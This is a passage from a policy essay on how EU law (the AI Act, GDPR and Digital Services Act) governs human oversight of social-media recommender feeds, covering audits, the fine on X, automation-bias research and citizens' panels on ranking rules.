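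Marta already knows that a machine wrote the answer she got about the school. She would learn more from seeing which sources it used, what instructions the company gave it on political topics, and where to read the parents' case in their own words, but Article 50 doesn't require any of these.

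## Which human-oversight duties apply to recommender systems

Article 50 of the AI Act covers what users know about an AI system, and Article 14 covers how people can control one, including by overruling it or switching it off. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which include almost no feeds. The EU supervises large feeds mainly through the Digital Services Act, which holds companies responsible for the risks of their rankings but does not require a person to control what each ranking shows.

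### What Article 14 requires

The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it, must give that job to people with the necessary skills. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint the article in full. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

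- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Overseers do not have to approve every output. Under the article, only remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and that rule has exceptions for police and border authorities. For most systems, a human on the loop would be enough.

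These powers belong to the deployer's staff, not the public, and are meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If Article 14 applied to the news app that kept showing football to a woman, it would let an employee, but not the woman herself, override the ranking.

According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and apparently the first that any EU law has named. They argue that the Act is wrong to make the provider responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of the bias, because it arises among the deployer's staff, partly for organisational reasons that the provider does not control. This problem would matter less for a social feed, because the platform usually both builds and runs it.

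It is also unclear how to check whether oversight is effective. Langer and colleagues contrast two methods. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button. This is cheap but might pass oversight that does not work. Researchers could instead count how many bad outputs overseers catch while monitoring the system, which gives better evidence but is expensive. For a feed, the researchers would also have to agree on what a bad output is, because no later fact settles the correct order for forty posts about an election, whereas one can show that a credit score was wrong.

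### Why most feeds fall outside it

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add AI intended to influence elections or voting, as well as the recommender systems that very large social media platforms use to recommend users' posts. The final law kept the election category, as point 8(b), but dropped the recommender systems.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) set two conditions for point 8(b). The system's intended purpose must be to influence an election, a referendum, or whether or how people vote, and people must be directly exposed to its output.

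The Commission says explicitly that a general social feed is outside the high-risk category, while conceding that feeds which include political posts "de facto, have the potential to influence political opinions". The test is whether a system is meant to sway votes, regardless of whether it does. The ranking that moved X users' opinions in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment would therefore be exempt unless someone could show that X meant it to influence how they voted.

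A campaign's voter-targeting tool can be high-risk or exempt, depending on how the campaign uses it. The Commission counts software as high-risk if it predicts which residents might change their vote, chooses an advertisement for each and places it in their feeds. Campaign staff would need to be able to see whom the software was targeting, reject its choices and stop it. If the party used the same predictions only to print a list of doors for volunteers to knock on, residents would meet a volunteer rather than see the software's output. The tool would then probably be exempt, like software that schedules rallies or predicts donations.

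The democracy organisation EPD objects to this gap and, in *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), asks the Commission to include voter analysis whenever its results feed directly into attempts to influence voters. The draft already closes part of the gap, because it treats AI components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system. A vendor could not avoid the high-risk classification by splitting the predictions and the advertising into separate modules.

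The hardest case is a feed deliberately tuned for one party. Suppose a platform's owner tells the engineers to promote posts that favour a party for three months before an election. The feed seems to meet both conditions, because its purpose is to influence votes and users see the result. But the decisive factor is the purpose "as specified by the provider", and no owner would put that purpose in the documentation. A regulator would need internal messages or a witness to prove the real purpose. The draft's examples of high-risk systems mention recommenders only in connection with political advertising, and EPD wants a separate entry for those tuned to promote or suppress electoral content.

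Even if the regulator succeeded, the owner would not have to stop, because high-risk status does not ban a system. The European Commission describes political influence as legitimate if it complies with other laws. The platform would have to manage risks, keep records and appoint overseers. The overseers would have a stop button, but they would work for the person who ordered the slant, who would not want them to press it.

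Under the draft, a general-purpose chatbot is exempt if it refuses to give voting advice or provides only neutral information. EPD takes this to mean that a chatbot without such safeguards can count as high-risk, and wants the Commission to say so clearly. It is unclear whether refusals as easy to get around as those in NPR's test would be enough.

Software that asks voters for their views and recommends the closest party is also high-risk if it uses AI and not just a fixed scoring formula. Article 14 can therefore apply to a voting quiz but not to the feed where its users follow the campaign.

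The guidelines are not final. In September, EPD expected the Commission to adopt them by the end of 2026.

### The delay to December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July. The main reasons lawmakers gave were that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule.

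France will therefore elect a president in April 2027 before any campaign tool has to comply with Article 14. If a vendor puts a system on the market before December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Campaign software changes often, so this exemption may be short-lived, but it gives vendors a reason to describe their updates as minor.

For AI built into a very large platform, the Digital Omnibus also makes the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry". The Commission will first look at the risk assessments, safeguards and audits that law already requires of the platform. It can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

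### Why a ranking is rarely a "decision" under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is an older rule on human involvement. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Typical cases are when software refuses an online loan application or rejects a job applicant. The rule has exceptions for decisions based on a contract, consent or a specific law. In the first two cases, the person still has the right to have a human review the decision, to give their own view and to contest the outcome.

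A personalised feed is clearly automated, and it may also count as a "decision", because the EU's Court of Justice interprets that word broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a credit score is a decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

The difficulty is the size of the effect. Tom's app does not change his legal position by putting football above the school closure one Tuesday, and the loss is hard to compare with being refused a loan. Any serious effect comes from thousands of rankings over months, whereas Article 22 is written for single decisions. Europe's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that targeted advertising does not usually have a significant enough effect either, though it might if it is intrusive or exploits a known vulnerability. By that reasoning, a feed that exploited a teenager's depression would be easier to challenge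 than one that left Tom uninformed.

People who post have a stronger claim under Article 22 of the GDPR than people who only read. In 2024, the Amsterdam District Court applied the article to X, whose software had automatically made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch user, harder to find. The restriction affected him significantly because he used the account professionally.

Human review would do little for Tom anyway, because the app would produce dozens more rankings before an employee had examined one. He needs a way to change how the system ranks from now on, which Article 22 does not offer.

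### What the Digital Services Act asks instead

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) involves people at several points around a ranking. Article 20 applies to all online platforms except small ones, but the other duties in the table apply only to very large platforms and search engines.

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 20(6) | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on users' complaints, which a company may not leave entirely to software |
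| 34 | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as testing and adapting the recommender |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year |
| 40 | Give regulators data and explain how the recommender works; give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks |
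| 41 | Set up an independent compliance team whose head reports directly to the company's top management |

Article 20 comes closest to giving individuals access to a human, but it covers moderation, not ordinary ranking. Suppose the mother without a car writes an angry post about the school closure, and the platform's software misclassifies it as harassment and demotes it. She has at least six months to complain, free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint. If the system instead ranks the post low because it predicts few clicks, just as few people will see it, but neither she nor Tom, who never learns that the post exists, has that right.

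Articles 34 and 35 apply to ordinary ranking. A company must consider how its recommender's design affects risks to elections, civic discourse and fundamental rights. It must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years and provide them on request, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The Commission's case over TikTok's rabbit holes relies on these two articles.

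The weakness of these duties is that the company writes its own risk assessment. Liberties and EPD reviewed how platforms report risks and criticised them for listing many safeguards without baseline figures or any measure of how much the system amplifies particular content. Without such numbers, an outsider cannot tell whether a safeguard worked. Liberties and EPD call recommenders the hardest part of systemic risk to assess.

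The annual audit is meant to correct this. An auditor who does not give a fully positive opinion must recommend changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it will not. But the company chooses and pays the auditor. Meta's auditor approved Facebook feed options that a Dutch court found unlawful.

Article 40 lets outsiders check recommenders more directly. The Commission can demand that a company explain its recommender's design, logic and testing, and approved researchers can apply for unpublished data. A researcher could use such data to work out which political parties a feed had shown to which users.

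Article 41 contains the closest equivalent to the expert group's "human in command". The compliance team must be independent of the staff who run the service, and top management must approve the company's approach to systemic risks and review it at least once a year. Directors therefore cannot easily claim that the ranking was the engineers' responsibility, but the law does not require them to put users' agency ahead of watch time.

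Enforcement is slow. On 17 December 2024, after the Romanian presidential vote of 24 November, the Commission opened a case about TikTok's handling of election risks. The announcement, reprinted in the textbook chapter *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections*, cites the risk that people could use coordinated or automated accounts to manipulate the recommender. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, which covers the period to February 2026, lists TikTok's recommenders and election risks among the investigations still open.

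### The draft election guidelines

The Commission can issue guidelines on what it expects under Article 35. In its 2024 guidelines on elections, it told very large platforms to adapt their recommenders to empower users and to make content that threatens elections less viral, according to EUbusiness. Such guidelines are not binding in themselves, but a company that does not follow them must prove that its own measures work equally well, according to a Commission press release quoted by IRIS Merlin, a media law newsletter.

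In March 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, asked for an urgent update with stricter controls on platforms' algorithms, as Tar and Bertuzzi (2026) report in *Macron calls for urgent update of EU digital rules guidance*. The Commission published a draft on 10 November and took comments until 23 November. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* summarises what it would expect of recommenders:

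- Platforms should identify and assess suspicious trends before they go viral.
- They should test their algorithms for manipulation before every national election.
- They should record the changes they make to their recommenders in the six months before a vote.

Within 30 days of the election, they should also report to the Commission and national authorities on how they reduced risks, and publish a version of that report.

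"Manipulation" here seems to mean mainly outsiders exploiting the recommender system, as the Commission suspects happened in Romania. A test for that would show whether a network of fake accounts can push a candidate into people's feeds, but it might not detect an owner slanting the ranking.

Under the draft, a sudden boost for one party's posts should appear in the record of changes, which would already exist when suspicion arose. At present the Commission has to suspect a platform before ordering it to preserve such evidence. On 17 January 2025, five weeks before Germany's federal election, it ordered X to preserve documents about changes to its algorithms for the rest of that year, according to Democracy Reporting International. A platform's owner could leave the boost out of the record, but would then have to keep every engineer who knew about it quiet.

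A six-month period is hard to apply, however, because elections can be called at shorter notice. Germany's governing coalition collapsed less than four months before that election, so a platform that waited for a date would have started its record too late. Since the 27 member states hold elections at different times, it is sensible to keep the record continuously. Platforms would also need to know what counts as a change. If a model retrains on new clicks every day, the ranking can drift towards one party without anyone changing a setting.

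The tests are tied to national elections, so a vote for the council that wants to close a school would not trigger one.

### Is the gap a flaw?

The argument for covering feeds is that a feed that shifts a voter's priorities affects her in the same way whether or not anyone intended it. A test based on declared purpose rewards companies for not asking what their systems do. It also singles out minor tools such as voting quizzes, even though these, unlike feeds, at least disclose that they are recommending a party.

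Some services, such as a social network with 20 million users in the EU, are too small for Articles 34 to 41 of the Digital Services Act. Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply to them either, unless their owners intend to influence votes. Parliament's 2023 proposal would not have changed this, since it covered only the recommenders of very large platforms.

Defenders of the final text can answer that Article 14 works best where a machine produces a recommendation about a patient or a job applicant, and a trained person can look at the evidence and disagree. A feed produces far too many rankings for a person to review each one, and each matters very little. Its risks lie in the overall pattern, which the Digital Services Act requires companies to assess. Applying both laws to the same ranking might mainly produce a second set of documents.

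More staff control would not necessarily serve users, because an employee who can override political rankings could introduce a distortion as well as correct one. Under the agency requirement, users should also have a say, which Article 14 would not give them.

Leaving ordinary feeds out of Article 14 seems defensible for the largest platforms, as long as the Commission enforces the other law and insists on figures that outsiders can check. It is harder to defend a test that lets an owner deliberately favour a party and avoid the duties by keeping quiet about it. EPD's proposed entry would help by making clear that such a feed is covered, though a regulator would still have to prove what the owner intended.

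### The free-expression objection

Any public supervision of feeds raises the worry that governments will use it to control political speech. The European Commission is a political body and can impose heavy fines under the Digital Services Act. Even if it never orders a company to demote a post, a company that fears a fine for letting harmful material spread, and faces none for hiding too much, has a reason to demote lawful posts that might cause trouble. The interests the law protects include "civic discourse", a term vague enough to make the fear of a fine reasonable.

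The European Commission replies that its draft election guidelines are content-neutral, single out no viewpoint and make "no suggestion or request to delete lawful content". That answers only part of the objection, because a platform can leave a post up but rank it so low that few people see it. Looking for suspicious trends also requires judgement, because two hundred parents who post the same slogan about their school on the same evening may look much like a network of fake accounts.

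A duty to reduce risks to civic discourse is more dangerous in this respect than a duty to record changes or give researchers data, because it depends on officials' opinions of posts, at least when someone has to decide whether the platform has reduced the risk enough. Courts can review the Commission's decisions, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression, but a company may prefer to demote a few thousand posts rather than spend years defending them in court.

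The power that platforms already hold also counts against the objection. Without supervision, a platform's owner alone decides what millions of people see before an election. That is a reason for public scrutiny of the owner's choices, but not for officials to make them instead.

American law gives the objection much more weight. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate content. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority said that a platform engages in expression protected by the First Amendment when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards. A state may not interfere with that expression merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. Courts would almost certainly strike down an American law that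 set targets for political diversity in feeds.

The majority expressly left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, doubted that a platform expresses anything when its algorithm shows each user whatever they seem likely to enjoy. Most real feeds both rank by predicted engagement and demote spam or abuse. The appeals court that considered California's law on addictive feeds therefore said that whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works.

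Treating a ranking as the platform's own speech can also expose the company to liability. Weeks after *Moody*, a federal appeals court relied on that decision in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but the court held that this protection did not cover the recommendation because it was TikTok's own expression.

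An owner who deliberately tuned a feed to favor one party would have a strong claim to constitutional protection in the United States, but that intention could make the feed high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

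## How people can oversee a system that ranks without them

No law requires a person to check each ranking before a user sees it, and no company could hire enough people to do it. Suppose a platform has 100 million users and shows each one 300 posts a day, which makes 30 billion placements. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each placement would check 2,880 in an eight-hour day without breaks, so the platform would need about 10.4 million reviewers.

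Many of those placements show the same post to different people. If the placements came from 10 million posts, about 3,500 reviewers could look at every post once. But the reviewers would check only whether each post was acceptable in itself. A clip of politicians shouting may break no rule, and the reviewer could not tell that it was the ninth such clip Marta had seen that evening.

Checking a sample of placements takes far less work than checking them all. One reviewer could check 10,000 random placements in three and a half days and estimate the share that were political attacks to within about one percentage point. But a fault that affects one placement in 100,000 would probably not appear in the sample, even though it would occur 300,000 times a day. To find rabbit holes, the reviewer would also have to sample whole feeds, because the harm comes from repetition.

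### A gate or a switch

The expert group's three forms of human involvement do not all suit a feed equally well. A human in the loop can approve a few prominent items, as editors do when they choose a news app's front page, but cannot approve billions of personal rankings. Humans on the loop are the engineers who monitor the running system, and humans in command are the directors who decide whether to rank political posts by engagement at all.

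*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the first two forms by what would happen without the person. Someone is in the loop if the system cannot produce a result without her contribution, which makes her a "gate". She is on the loop if the system runs without her but she can block or change what it does, which makes her a "switch". A manager is a gate if the software acts only after she approves, and a switch if it acts unless she objects within a minute, though the two screens might look almost the same.

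For Baum and Laux, an overseer stands outside the process and can stop it. A person who must click "approve" on every result is part of what makes the process run, and she may click without looking. An overseer must also be prepared to monitor the process and able to intervene well enough to reduce the risks substantially, so a stop button is not enough if nobody has learned to use it.

Their distinction also explains why a user can be involved in a system without controlling it. The system builds Marta's feed from her past clicks, and only when she opens the app. She is arguably a necessary part of this process, but she does not oversee it.

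Overseers can watch a system live and stop a result before it takes effect, review the logs later and change how the system behaves in future, or set limits in advance and revise them after seeing the results. Baum and Laux illustrate the third approach with a car's emergency brakes, which act too fast for anyone to correct, although people can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. Ranking also happens too fast for people to correct each result, so live intervention is realistic only for events that unfold over minutes or hours, such as a post going viral.

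An overseer's judgement can also come to depend on the system she oversees. Baum and Laux describe a clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has changed over years of working with a warning system. An engineer who has long judged feeds by their engagement figures may likewise stop noticing what those figures don't measure.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and finds two flaws. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies ask of them. The policies also make matters worse by reassuring the public about faulty systems and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to junior staff.

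Automation bias is one reason the checking fails. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

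Combining people with AI does not reliably improve decisions either. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Performance fell where the AI was already better than people and rose where it was not. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean advertising a human in the loop without evidence that the person makes any difference.

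These findings come from medicine, courts and welfare offices, where a person judges one case at a time. Green uses "human oversight" to mean this kind of case-by-case judgment, and treats institutional controls separately. His first criticism therefore applies to only part of a platform's work. For example, it applies when software flags two hundred parents using the same slogan as a fake network and an employee has a minute to decide whether to agree. His warning about false reassurance applies more widely, since a company can always say that its staff monitor the feed.

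### Where people can act

| Point of intervention | Who acts | What they see | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective and weights | Directors, senior engineers | Business goals, earlier test results | They favour revenue or the owner's politics |
| Approving a change | Product managers | Results from a trial on some users | The trial is too short, or engagement outweighs everything else |
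| Watching metrics | Engineers on duty | Running totals and alarms | False alarms bury real ones, or the change is too gradual |
| Slowing or stopping spread | Safety staff | Posts that are spreading unusually fast | They act too late, or hold back a lawful campaign |
| Hearing appeals | Trained reviewers, outside bodies | One post and its author's complaint | Most people never complain |
| Auditing from outside | Auditors, researchers, regulators | Documents and data | The company controls the evidence |

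The choice of objective has the widest effect, because a single weight in the ranking score influences every placement. Outsiders also see less of this choice than of any other, even when a company publishes the weights.

Staff can get good information from a test before launch and still make a poor decision. In November 2020 The New York Times reported on an internal Facebook trial of a model that demoted posts users would probably consider "bad for the world". The model worked, but people opened Facebook less often. The company then approved a weaker version that left more of those posts in the feed and did not reduce visits. Staff had seen both results, so if the decision was a mistake, it was in how they weighed them.

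Alarms can sound too often or miss gradual changes. If a team watches 200 metrics and each sets off a false alarm on 1% of days, the team will get about two false alarms a day and may start to ignore alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but delay the discovery of real faults. Either threshold can miss gradual changes. If one party's share of political views rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, an alarm that compares each day with the one before and sounds only at a two-point change will miss a rise of nine points in three months. Comparing each day with a fixed date would catch the rise, but only if the team was already counting views by party.

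Slowing the spread of posts gives people time to review them. Staff can pause recommendations of a fast-growing post until someone has reviewed it, or make every post harder to share, regardless of content. In April 2020 WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding much-forwarded messages to more than one chat at a time, and soon reported that the number of such messages had dropped by 70%. A general limit like this spares staff from judging viewpoints, but it slows a true flood warning as much as a rumour.

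### Reading the appeal figures

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must publish reports on how many complaints they receive about moderation, how many decisions they reverse, and how accurate their automated tools are. They must also send the reasons for individual decisions to a public database. The European Commission discussed the database and the reports with the largest platforms on 2 December 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

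The reversal figures do not measure how often the software is wrong, because many people with a good case never complain and some complain without one. Suppose software removes a million posts, 20,000 authors complain, and staff restore 6,000 of the posts. The company has reversed 30% of the decisions that people challenged, but only 0.6% of all its removals. To estimate the error rate, reviewers would have to recheck a random sample of removals without seeing what the software had decided.

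Outside appeals are also an unreliable measure of how often platforms make wrong decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that hears disputes with platforms, said in its first report, published in September 2025, that it had overturned the platform's decision in more than three quarters of about 1,500 cases. But some users won by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed content, and people who take a case that far are not typical users.

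### What the audits have found

The annual audit results look worse when counted by platform than by obligation. In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion and only Stripchat received a fully positive one, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. KPMG (2026), which audits platforms itself, found that only 6% of the opinions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. The two counts differ because a single failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative. Google (2025) complained about this rule, saying that its auditor had found its services compliant with 94% of the obligations checked.

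Neither count shows whether a feed endangers an election. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) explains that auditors in the first round mostly checked whether companies had documented a process for assessing risks. Several auditors recommended clearer rules on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say that any particular feature should have had one. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that the platforms had defined compliance benchmarks for themselves.

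X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to reach negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender. It also criticised X's treatment of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", a policy of leaving more borderline posts up but limiting how far they spread. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected the company to consider whether it also created risks.

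X declined to follow these recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation, and hired a different auditor, BDO. Following guidance from an industry group, BDO gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation. The group reasons that the Commission may hold evidence an auditor has not seen. Albert points out that the law lets companies change auditors, and that some other EU rules require them to. But if auditors withhold their opinion wherever the Commission has opened a case, the public loses an independent check on the matters under most suspicion.

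Platforms may also fare better when their auditors sound confident than when they admit gaps in the evidence. *Beyond the Checkbox* compares first-round audits of four large platforms. TikTok's auditor admitted that it lacked the evidence to tell whether the feed controls had worked throughout the year, and it reached a negative conclusion. YouTube's auditor reached a positive conclusion, stating that users' choices influenced the recommendations but giving no measure of how much.

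Inspecting a platform's own explanations is a poor substitute for testing its feed. The same paper cites an experiment in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts, although those accounts had never commented on anything. *Beyond the Checkbox* proposes that auditors test feeds with bots, as academic researchers already do with "Not interested" buttons.

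Repeated reporting has not yet made up for these weaknesses. In EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, EPD and Liberties compare the platforms' 2024 and 2025 risk reports and find no meaningful change in how the platforms describe and address threats to civic discourse and elections. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to a lack of shared standards and proposes a decision tree that makes assessors record which right is at stake, who is affected and how severely. The 2026 reports are now coming out, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library that lets outsiders compare reports across companies and years.

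### The fine on X and the fight over data

The company does not pay independent researchers, but they need its data. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision that a platform had broken the Digital Services Act (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it had obstructed researchers' access to public data, but the fine did not concern X's ranking.

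*What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of the total to data access. X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, handled applications poorly, restricted how much data researchers could get and for how long, and forbidden them to collect it themselves. X argued that the data was confidential, but sold equivalent access to anyone for $5,000 a month.

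In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to fix this, which includes free access for eligible researchers and faster handling of applications. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient, partly because of how X proposed to audit it. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan.

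X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X, accusing the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission replied that it enforces the law objectively and has plenty of evidence.

The public could not easily judge that evidence because the Commission had not published its decision. The text became available only in January 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. A copy of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) on the US House Judiciary Committee's website still has a warning to distribute it only on a "need to know" basis. A regulator that fines a company for lack of transparency should publish its own reasons,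 with business secrets removed.

Even researchers with access to platform data may get a distorted picture. Bekavac and Palmieri used automated accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok recommended during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, then looked for the same posts in the companies' official research tools. Instagram's tool covers only accounts above a certain number of followers, which alone excluded 49.35% of the posts Instagram users saw. On TikTok, 17.7% to 23.3% of posts became inaccessible within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. The tools also left out labels showing that a platform had demoted a post. Researchers could therefore study what people had posted better than how the platforms had ranked it.

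In its plan, X promises "appropriate volumes of data" but doesn't define them. Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to compare what researchers can retrieve with what users see. An audit that only confirmed that X had an application form and charged no fee would miss the problem they found.

### Is oversight by staff enough?

Even if engineers spotted every fault within the hour and reviewers decided every appeal correctly, these internal controls would only ensure that the feed did what the company intended. Citizens would have had no part in deciding what that should be, and the feed might still not serve them.

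Staff oversight protects people from some errors, but it does not give them the influence over decisions that, according to the Council of Europe, democracy assumes they have. Employees answer to managers, who answer to owners. Regulators are indirectly linked to voters because they enforce laws written by elected legislators, but for good reason they may not dictate how much attention each political party gets.

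Green instead proposes institutional oversight for government algorithms. An agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that any human checks work, and could not proceed until the public had reviewed and approved the case. Requiring public approval for a private feed would invite political control of speech. A milder version seems workable. Before a major change to how it ranks political content, a very large platform would publish its reasons and test results, take objections and answer them. It could make urgent fixes first, but they would face the same scrutiny afterwards.

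### Letting citizens decide on ranking rules

Open votes are one way to give users influence, but few people take part. From 2009 Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies and promised to be bound by the result if 30% of active users voted. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook made the changes anyway, because with a billion users the vote needed about 300 million voters to be binding.

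A citizens' assembly avoids the turnout problem by inviting a randomly selected group. It gives them information and time to discuss it, then asks for their recommendations. Stray's mini-publics would apply this to recommenders. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries online to discuss bullying in virtual reality. This showed that a company can organise such discussions at this scale, but Meta chose the subject and was free to ignore the answers.

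Governments can give an assembly more weight. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry invited about 450 randomly chosen citizens to discuss online information, including fraudulent deepfake advertisements. Parliament passed a law that year requiring platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. None of these trials let citizens decide how a feed ranks political posts, so the evidence that they could do it well is indirect.

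A panel could judge the results of a ranking system, though it would be a poor judge of whether a reply should be worth five likes or fifteen. Members could use two versions of a feed for a month, see how each affected hostility, news knowledge and time spent, and hear from people who preferred each one. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge produced a choice of this kind, between slightly less polarization and a slightly better experience. Reasonable people could choose either, and engineers have no special authority to make that decision.

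Even a randomly selected panel of 150 would include, on average, only three members of a group that makes up 2% of users, and would have about a 5% chance of including none. The mother without a car might lose the argument on the panel as easily as in the feed, so organisers should also invite evidence from the people a proposed rule would affect most.

The company's power to choose what a panel is asked is harder to deal with. The company could ask the panel to choose the colour of a button and advertise the result as democratic control. An independent body should therefore choose the questions, and the company should have to adopt each of the panel's recommendations or explain publicly why it will not, as it already must with an auditor's.
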